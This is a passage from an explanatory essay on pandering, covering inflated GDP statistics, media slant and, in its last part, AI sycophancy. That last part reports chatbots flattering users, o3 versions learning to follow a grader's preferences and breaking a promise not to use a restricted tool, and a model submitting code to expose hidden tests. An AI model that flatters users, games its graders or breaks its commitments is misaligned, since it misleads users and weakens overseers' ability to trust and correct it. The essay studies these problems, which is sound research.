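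In an interview, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), Martinez explained that the extra growth is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check. International trade, which other parties can verify, shows no such inflation. This difference is further evidence of exaggeration. Autocracies may really spend more on public investment, but that alone would not explain why the gap changes with the incentive to exaggerate.

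Martinez's 35 percent figure measures how much more autocracies overstate growth than democracies do. Chan and coauthors found that democracies overstate it too, and that an overstatement of about 1 percent preceded a rise of about 0.5 percent in voters' support for the incumbent. If they are right, autocracies exaggerate growth by more than 35 percent in total.

The light data also have faults. The older satellites could not distinguish bright city centres from very bright ones, light spilled into neighbouring areas, and a different satellite system later replaced them. Regan (2025) helped compile a series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects these problems and predicts local development in low-income settings better than the raw data. These errors would create a false gap only if they affected autocracies and democracies differently, so repeating Martinez's comparison with the corrected series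 would be a useful check.

### China's growth figures

Local governments in China still supply the data behind the national accounts, and they are rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets. The National Bureau of Statistics knows this and lowers their figures. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) puts the average correction since the mid-2000s at about 5 percent of GDP. When statisticians measure GDP by production, the whole difference between local and national figures comes from industrial output.

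To test whether these corrections were large enough, Chen and colleagues used value-added tax records and other local indicators that officials are less likely to manipulate. Tax records are harder to inflate because a local government can't collect tax on factory output it has invented. According to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, the corrections were about right until 2008 and too small afterwards. The study estimated that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate. Over eight years, an error of that size would leave reported GDP more than 13 percent too high.

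Night lights also suggest that local officials exaggerate GDP. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) estimated the relationship between light and China's national GDP, then used it to predict GDP in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. Between 2011 and 2019, reported local figures averaged about 2.3 percentage points above the predictions. If the national figures were also too high, as Chen and colleagues found, local officials exaggerated by more than this.

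The pattern in China may be more general. *Governments manipulate official statistics* (2024) compared official GDP with GDP predicted from night-time lights, and found more manipulation in decentralized countries and less in democracies and open economies.

The national bureau can correct local figures because it works for the central government, not local governments. But the central government has growth targets of its own, and no technique protects statisticians from a superior who dislikes their results. The Becker Friedman Institute cites an extreme case in which the officials in charge of the 1937 Soviet census were executed because its results were unwelcome.

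Night lights are a good check partly because few officials' careers have depended on them. A governor who expected promotion for a brighter province could install street lamps. Central governments might therefore do better to use several outside measures without announcing which ones they will compare with the reports. Hiding the evaluator's identity similarly improved the work of the graduates in China's townships.

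## Do news media tell audiences what they already believe?

Most people who read about a war, a trial or the economy have no independent evidence to check the story against. They choose a newspaper or channel before they can find out whether it is accurate, and often they never find out. A news outlet is therefore in much the same position as an adviser or an elected official. It depends on the approval of its principal, the audience, which shows that approval by buying, watching or clicking.

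Outlets seldom need to lie to win their audience's approval. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine two stories about a rise in US unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work and quotes an economist who blames the government. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 percent and quotes a strategist who recommends buying shares. Neither story contains anything false, but the first leaves out where the rate started and the second leaves out where it ended. Choosing details in this way is called slant.

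### Readers who enjoy agreement

Readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model like news that fits their beliefs, but they also dislike heavy slant. If all readers share one belief, the most profitable report is

report = (a × belief + c × facts) / (a + c)

where a is how much readers enjoy confirmation and c is how much they dislike slant. Suppose both are 1, and the news is about a government's economic record, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The facts come out at 0.4. The table shows what papers print if all readers put the record at 2, and if readers' beliefs are spread evenly between −2 and 2.

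| Readers' beliefs | One paper | Two competing papers |
|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| Spread from −2 to 2 | 0.2 | −1.3 and 1.7 |

When readers agree, a second newspaper makes news cheaper but no more accurate. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that coverage of foreign countries often fits this case. When readers disagree, a single paper aims for the middle to keep them all, while two papers split the market. Each competing paper then slants its news as if its readers held more extreme beliefs than any of them actually do. Two similar papers would have to undercut each other's prices, and moving apart lets both charge more. Much news is now free, so this incentive to move toward the extremes is probably weaker than it was for printed newspapers.

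When two newspapers slant in opposite directions, they leave out different facts, so someone who reads both can recover the whole story. If both slant the same way, they leave out much the same facts, and reading a second paper adds little. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does, though only for the few who read both sides.

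### Readers who want only the truth

In the same model, readers who care only about information get news without slant, even from a monopoly, but they know how each newspaper slants before they buy it. *Media Bias and Reputation*, published in 2006 by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, models readers who have to judge an outlet's quality from its reports. In this second model, outlets slant their news even though nobody enjoys slant.

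Suppose a newspaper investigates whether a minister took a bribe. Half of newspapers are excellent and always find the truth, and the other half are right 80 percent of the time. A reader thinks the minister is 70 percent likely to be innocent. If papers print what they find, an excellent one will report guilt 30 percent of the time and an ordinary one 38 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). After a report of guilt, the reader's estimate of the chance that the paper is excellent is

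0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44 percent

A report that clears the minister raises the estimate to 53 percent. For a reader who thinks the minister is 70 percent likely to be guilty, the two figures are reversed. These readers can reason correctly from the same report and reach opposite views of which newspaper to trust.

Reporters at an ordinary paper may find evidence of the minister's guilt when their readers mostly believe in the minister's innocence. Even allowing for the readers' prior belief, the evidence is 63 percent likely to be right. Printing it still hurts the paper's reputation unless the truth comes out before readers decide whether to renew their subscriptions. A paper that turns out to have been right has a 56 percent chance of being excellent, and one that was wrong has no chance. With these numbers, a paper that wants the best possible reputation will print the evidence if the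 truth has a better than 38 percent chance of coming out in time.

Slant should therefore be rare in weather forecasts and common in stories about the long-run effects of a tax, much as officials pander less when voters see a policy's results before the election. In this model competition also reduces slant by exposing mistakes, because a paper whose readers dislike the minister has a strong incentive to publish the documents. Exposure would reduce slant much less in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, since readers who enjoy agreement may stay with a paper they know is slanted.

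### "Death tax" or "estate tax"?

To test whether newspapers follow their readers, *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats, referring to the same tax, said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The ratio of "estate tax" to "death tax" was almost 14 to 1 in the Washington Post, which many people regard as liberal, and 1.3 to 1 in the more conservative Washington Times.

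Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used a computer to find the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats in Congress and to count them in the news pages of 433 daily papers. For each paper, they then estimated how Republican a member of Congress would be if they used the same mix of phrases.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers in more Republican areas sounded more Republican. Readers' politics explained about 22 percent of the differences in measured slant between newspapers in the same state, while the owner's identity explained about 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they tested their measure of slant on members of Congress, whose politics they knew, about 63 percent of the variation was noise. If the same is true of newspapers, readers' politics explains roughly three-fifths of the variation that isn't noise.

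Papers with the same owner resemble one another (a correlation of 0.29), but much of this seems to be because owners tend to buy papers in similar places. After adjusting for each paper's state and for local voting, the correlation falls to 0.09.

Right-leaning newspapers might also have made their readers Republican, rather than leaning right because their readers already were. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked this by predicting an area's politics from how often people there had gone to church between 1972 and 1998, which newspapers are unlikely to have affected. The link between slant and these predicted politics was about as strong as the link with the area's actual politics. Circulation data also show that, within the same city's market, right-leaning papers sell relatively better in Republican neighbourhoods. The average paper's slant was close to the level that would have earned it the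 most, and moving one standard deviation from that level would have cost it an estimated 18 percent of its circulation profit.

This is good evidence that papers cater to readers, but weaker evidence that they pander in the strict sense. The index compares papers with one another, not with the truth. A paper that writes "death tax" for readers who already use the phrase may be giving them the same facts in familiar words. We also can't tell from the results whether readers want agreement or accuracy, since papers would match their readers in both models. And most of the papers had no rival in the same city, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of competition.

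### Taste or trust?

Experiments on what people choose to read come closer to separating the two motives. In 2022 the economists Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth reported offering US Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and telling some of them that it would be fact-checked. People expected the fact-checked version to be more accurate. But when the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking hardly changed overall demand, because it raised demand among moderate Democrats and lowered it among those with strong views. When the stories came from a source on the other side, fact-checking raised demand among Democrats in general.

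The moderates behaved like Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers, and the strong partisans behaved more like Mullainathan and Shleifer's, so each model may be right about part of the audience. An outlet that depends on committed partisans would have less to gain from accuracy than one with a moderate readership.

In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random selection of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Those viewers learned things Fox had covered little, and some of their opinions about the pandemic and President Trump shifted. They also became less confident that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. When the payments stopped, they largely went back to Fox. This is hard to explain if viewers want only accuracy, because they had just learned that their usual channel left things out. Habit and liking for the presenters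 may also have drawn them back.

### Channels that change their viewers

Unlike the supervisor's opinion in Prendergast's model of yes-men, an audience's opinion can move, and an outlet can help to move it.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, measured how watching Fox News affects voting by using the numbers that US cable companies give to channels. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the number often depended on accidents such as which slots were free when the company added the channel. A typical difference in Fox News's position led people to watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican share of the presidential vote among those viewers by about 0.3 percentage points. Low numbers do not seem to simply reflect local demand for Fox, because its cable position did not predict how much local satellite subscribers watched it,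 and they all see the same national line-up.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers prefer channels close to their own politics and also drift toward the politics of what they watch, so each process strengthens the other. According to the model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The estimated effect grew as the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved right. The 2000 figure is close to other researchers' estimate from comparing towns with and without Fox. The 2008 figure is much less secure because it extrapolates from the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to the removal of a whole channel for years.

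This feedback loop makes pandering harder to recognize, because a channel that confirms its viewers' beliefs today may have helped create those beliefs a few years earlier.

The study also found that Fox's coverage was well to the right of the position that would have attracted the most viewing, which is puzzling if channels simply give audiences what they want. In 2008 a move toward the centre would have added about 35 minutes a week to average viewing of roughly 60 minutes. Fox may have given up viewers to gain influence, but it did not necessarily give up money. In 2015 it got 64 percent of its revenue from fees that cable companies paid to carry it, and a cable company may pay more for a channel that differs from the others. Advertisers also value some viewers more than others.

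MSNBC's history looks more like the split market in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. Its coverage was close to CNN's in the early 2000s, but it began moving left in 2006 as a business strategy.

### Owners whom viewers don't punish

Owners appear to have much more freedom in local television than Gentzkow and Shapiro found they had in newspapers. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of local station purchases by the three largest US station groups, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray. The data cover 216 purchases and transcripts from more than 600 stations.

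| Buyer | Coverage of local events and politicians | Advertising during local news |
|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | About 10% less | 6.4% more |
| Nexstar | About 10% more | 4.3% more |
| Gray | No clear change | No clear change |

If local viewers' preferences had driven these changes, the effect should not have depended so much on who bought the station. Ratings did not measurably fall after Sinclair took over, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 3 percent. Ratings rose somewhat under Nexstar, but the difference between the two companies' stations could be due to chance. Martin and colleagues also describe earlier research finding that stations gave more time to national politics and adopted more conservative language after Sinclair bought them.

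Viewers may not have noticed, or may not have minded enough to switch. A local newscast also includes weather, sport and crime, and someone who watches for the weather will put up with a good deal of politics. Viewers who don't leave put no pressure on the owner. This insulates the station from its audience, much as life tenure insulates a judge, so its broadcasts depend more on the owner's aims. Those aims can be good for viewers, as the increase in local coverage at Nexstar's stations shows. The newspapers' readers cared more about slant, which probably explains why those papers' owners mattered less.

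Advertisers are another principal, with different interests from the audience. Ellman and Germano quote Patrick Le Lay, then head of the French channel TF1, who said the channel sold Coca-Cola "human brain time". A channel that sells this needs viewers who are receptive to advertising, and it benefits from informing them only if that keeps them watching.

### Feeds ranked by reactions

A newspaper subscriber gives or withholds approval perhaps once a year, while people on social media do it hundreds of times a day. Most large platforms rank posts by engagement, putting first the ones that software predicts each user will click on, answer or share. Posts that get reactions reach more people, so writers and outlets compete for the approval of readers who judge a post within seconds, long before anyone could check it.

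Social media ranking can narrow what people see even when they ask for variety. In a large field experiment that the economist Ro'ee Levy published in 2021, Facebook users who agreed to follow outlets from the other side of politics visited those outlets' websites more and came to dislike the other party less. But Facebook's software was less likely to show them posts from those outlets than from outlets on their own side, even when they followed both.

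People also engage with things that annoy them, so engagement is an imperfect measure of approval. In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for each user with the newest posts from accounts the user followed. The ranking favoured political posts that expressed anger and hostility toward the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and those posts left them with a worse opinion of their opponents. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown users more posts from their own side. Ranking by stated approval may therefore come closer than ranking by engagement to telling people what they already believe.

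Feeds can also change opinions, as cable channels can. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 on an experiment that randomly assigned US users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked feed or a chronological one. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Moving the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. The experiment could not show how much of this came from chasing engagement and how much from other choices by the platform, whose owner has strong political views.

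### Many principals instead of one

A news outlet can support itself with a small part of the public and ignore everyone else's beliefs, whereas a yes-man must please his supervisor and an official needs a majority. As a result, outlets are biased in different directions. A country with many outlets usually has one that is eager to print what another left out, while a firm full of yes-men may have nobody who will contradict the boss.

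Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader corrects for slant, much as a rational supervisor corrects for flattery, but most people have less reason to make the effort. A firm that sets a price based on bad information loses its own money, whereas a voter who is wrong about the effects of a tax has only one vote among millions, so almost all the harm from the mistake falls on others. Someone who enjoys a slanted account can therefore keep reading it with little personal consequence.

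A newspaper also has to print one version for all its readers, which limits how closely it can match any one reader's beliefs. A ranked feed can show each user a different selection of stories. A chatbot that people prefer because it agrees with them can go further and write each user a different answer to fit what that user already believes.

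## Do AI systems trained on human approval behave like yes-men?

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on example conversations of how an assistant should answer. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same request and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers adjust the chatbot to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. Here the rater is the principal, the chatbot is the agent and the rating is the reward. Raters often choose without checking whether an answer is right, so their ratings express approval. In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

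### Approval as a goal for AI

Some researchers have proposed approval as a safer target for powerful AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an "approval-directed" agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If developers instead build a capable agent to pursue a goal and get the goal slightly wrong, the agent has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. An approval-directed agent whose overseer rates carelessly would probably do careless work, which the overseer could notice and fix.

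The drawback of this design is pandering. An approval-directed chess program plays moves that look good to its overseer, even when it could find better ones. Christiano accepts this limit and suggests making the overseer more capable along with the agent. One objection is that an agent searching through enough actions will find one whose description wins the overseer's approval for bad reasons. Christiano's overseer thinks at length, but people who rate chatbots may choose quickly.

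### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that blamed such problems on giving too much weight to short-term preferences in training. OpenAI later added a reward to GPT-5's training to discourage sycophancy, according to a note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

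AI systems are still sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

| What users described | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|
| Situations on which they wanted general advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
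| Harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No comparison | 47% |

The figure for people in the second row is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. They report that models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did, but this is best read as 49 percentage points. The Decoder reports that, for general advice, the models' rates were 38 to 55 points above the human rate of 39 percent.

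Which model is the most sycophantic depends on the test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. ELEPHANT checks advice for behaviors such as emotional validation and failure to question the user's assumptions. A model can keep to its correct answers under objection and still side with users who ask for advice about a personal conflict.

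Ye and colleagues also describe research showing that models represent agreement and praise separately, so researchers can increase one without the other. Reducing one kind of sycophancy therefore may not reduce the others. GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT despite OpenAI's changes. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94 percent considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts.

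### Does flattery from a chatbot change what people do?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

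These experiments compared a chatbot that affirmed the user's behaviour with one that disapproved of it, and all participants received advice. The results therefore show that affirming and critical advice have different effects, but not that people would have behaved better if they had never asked for advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), included a group without advice. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a right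 answer, they improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82 percent wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. But a yes-man's report can tell the boss something new, as in Prendergast's model, and slanted advice can likewise contain facts and counterarguments that the user had missed. When the economists instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the difference in arguments grew to 59 points and the benefit shrank, but this version still did not significantly push people apart compared with no advice.

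The two studies also seem to conflict on what users want. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to come back. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people prefer agreement to criticism but soon tire of it. Personal conflicts may also be a special case, because an answer about who was wrong affects how users see themselves much more than an answer about a portfolio does.

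### Where does the agreement come from?

If chatbots are yes-men because raters reward agreement, sycophancy should rise mainly when training on ratings begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The table shows the three models' average sycophancy score.

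| Test | After learning from text | After example conversations | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates users and their assumptions when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in the last two rows came from earlier training on example conversations. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of data may matter more than raters' preferences.

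This is good evidence that ratings are not the only cause, but human approval may still have influenced these models indirectly. Developers often train models on example conversations written by older chatbots, which may themselves have learned from human ratings. These models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones, whose developers may put more weight on users' reactions.

### A small bias under strong pressure

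Shapira and colleagues' formal model helps to explain why training on ratings increases sycophancy in some cases and reduces it in others. In the model, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training pressure, and the new probabilities add up to 1. The reward model infers rewards from raters' choices. If raters prefer agreement to correction 60 percent of the time, an agreeing answer earns ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 more than a correcting one.

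Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30 percent of the time before this training. The table shows how often it does so afterwards.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Training turns raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model to agree. If raters slightly prefer correction, the same training makes the model more honest.

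Strong training pressure can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 0, while 95 percent of agreeing answers earn −1 and the other 5 percent are charming enough to earn 3. Agreement earns a lower reward on average, and weak pressure (β = 0.5) reduces it from 30 to 26 percent. But strong pressure (β = 2) raises it to 90 percent, because it heavily favours the few charming answers. Stronger incentives also made things worse in Kartik and Van Weelden's model of officials, though for a different reason.

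To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then generated more answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. This made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. The balance between these two kinds of question may differ between models and tests, which would explain Yang and colleagues' mixed results.

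### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to flatter without representing who gives the reward. A human yes-man, by contrast, knows who decides his bonus and would change his opinions if his boss did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models do something similar, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, thousands in all. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. If a model tries to please users, each copy should adopt the style its documents attribute to users. Across 14 coding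 tests, later versions increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over the one preferred by users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead gave users and the leadership opposing preferences, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

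| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when its documents said that honesty was rewarded. Someone who tested it only in that case would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

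These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't show how the released model behaves. The grader was a program, and the tests mostly involved code. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can produce an agent that follows its judge, but not evidence about how much human raters like agreement. It also weakens the hope that an approval-seeking agent would at worst do careless work, although Christiano's agent follows an overseer's considered judgement rather than an automated score.

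More varied training may strengthen this tendency, because working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every task, while a trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that, with enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first.

### Where the comparison with yes-men holds

Chatbot users often state their opinions outright, whereas Prendergast's worker picks up only a hint of the supervisor's. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across seven model families. Like Prendergast's supervisor, users can counter this by asking the question without revealing what they think.

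A rater who writes a question based on a mistaken belief will probably favour the answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that having different people write the questions and rate the answers would reduce sycophancy, but they have not tested this.

Feedback reduces pandering less reliably in AI training than in the election models, where officials stop pandering if voters are likely enough to learn the truth before they vote. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, and when the check is correct, a model gets no reward for agreeing with a mistake. But training a model to be honest on these tasks doesn't necessarily make it honest on others. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 percent after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

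Automatic checks also have gaps. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. Soviet planners had a similar problem when they counted apartment blocks without checking whether they had roofs.

Hiding the evaluator worked in China's townships because graduates could no longer favour one supervisor over another. A chatbot usually learns from a reward model based on many raters, so it already has no particular person to please. This gives little protection if most raters prefer agreement, since training strengthens whatever they tend to reward. Hiding the grader's preferences might do more to discourage reward-seeking, but a model has many chances to infer them over many rounds of training.

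The last condition is whether the principal corrects for flattery. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users 95 percent of the time when they are right and 64 percent of the time when they are wrong. A user who is 50 percent sure of something should be only 60 percent sure after the chatbot agrees. If the user wrongly assumes that the chatbot agrees with mistakes just 5 percent of the time, agreement raises the user's confidence to 95 percent.

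Many users probably don't correct enough for sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When the researchers told some people that an answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person, those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

### What a chatbot doesn't share with an employee

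A chatbot has no salary, next job or reputation among its peers. In Holmström's model of career concerns, agents work because they expect others to judge them later, but Yang and colleagues' results can be explained without assuming that a model expects anything. Ye and colleagues point out that the dictionary meaning of sycophancy includes a selfish motive, which most AI researchers leave out because they can't observe it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) also treats AI sycophancy as a feature of how a system communicates, distinct from the human kind.

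These doubts apply most strongly to models of pandering in which the agent predicts how a principal will interpret each choice. The simpler claim, that rewarding agreement produces more of it, doesn't depend on such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues' experiment suggests that some AI models also respond to what they have learned about the judge, which makes them more like human yes-men.

The difference between a habit of agreeing and reward-seeking matters most when nobody is grading. Judges in Washington State stopped lengthening sentences before elections once they were in their last term, because they no longer needed votes. A reward-seeking model might likewise change its behaviour when it isn't graded, though not necessarily for the better. A chatbot with a trained habit of agreeing will go on agreeing, since the habit doesn't depend on a future reward. Better ratings could correct the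 habit, but they might only teach a reward-seeker what the graders currently want.

Researchers can run tests on models that they couldn't run on people. For example, they can give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its judges want, but they can't copy a governor and do the same with beliefs about voters. Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times before release, while voters may see an official face a crisis only once. These tests are less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

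Developers can also change the reward directly. In the example with a 60 percent preference for agreement, subtracting 0.41 from the reward for agreeing with a mistake would keep the rate of agreement at its original 30 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, developers need a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, and a model under strong pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

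A developer can commit to such a rule more easily than a boss can promise to forget who disagreed, because a program calculates the reward. But developers need users' approval to stay in business. Cheng and colleagues expect this to keep chatbots sycophantic and want regulators to require tests before release. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy.
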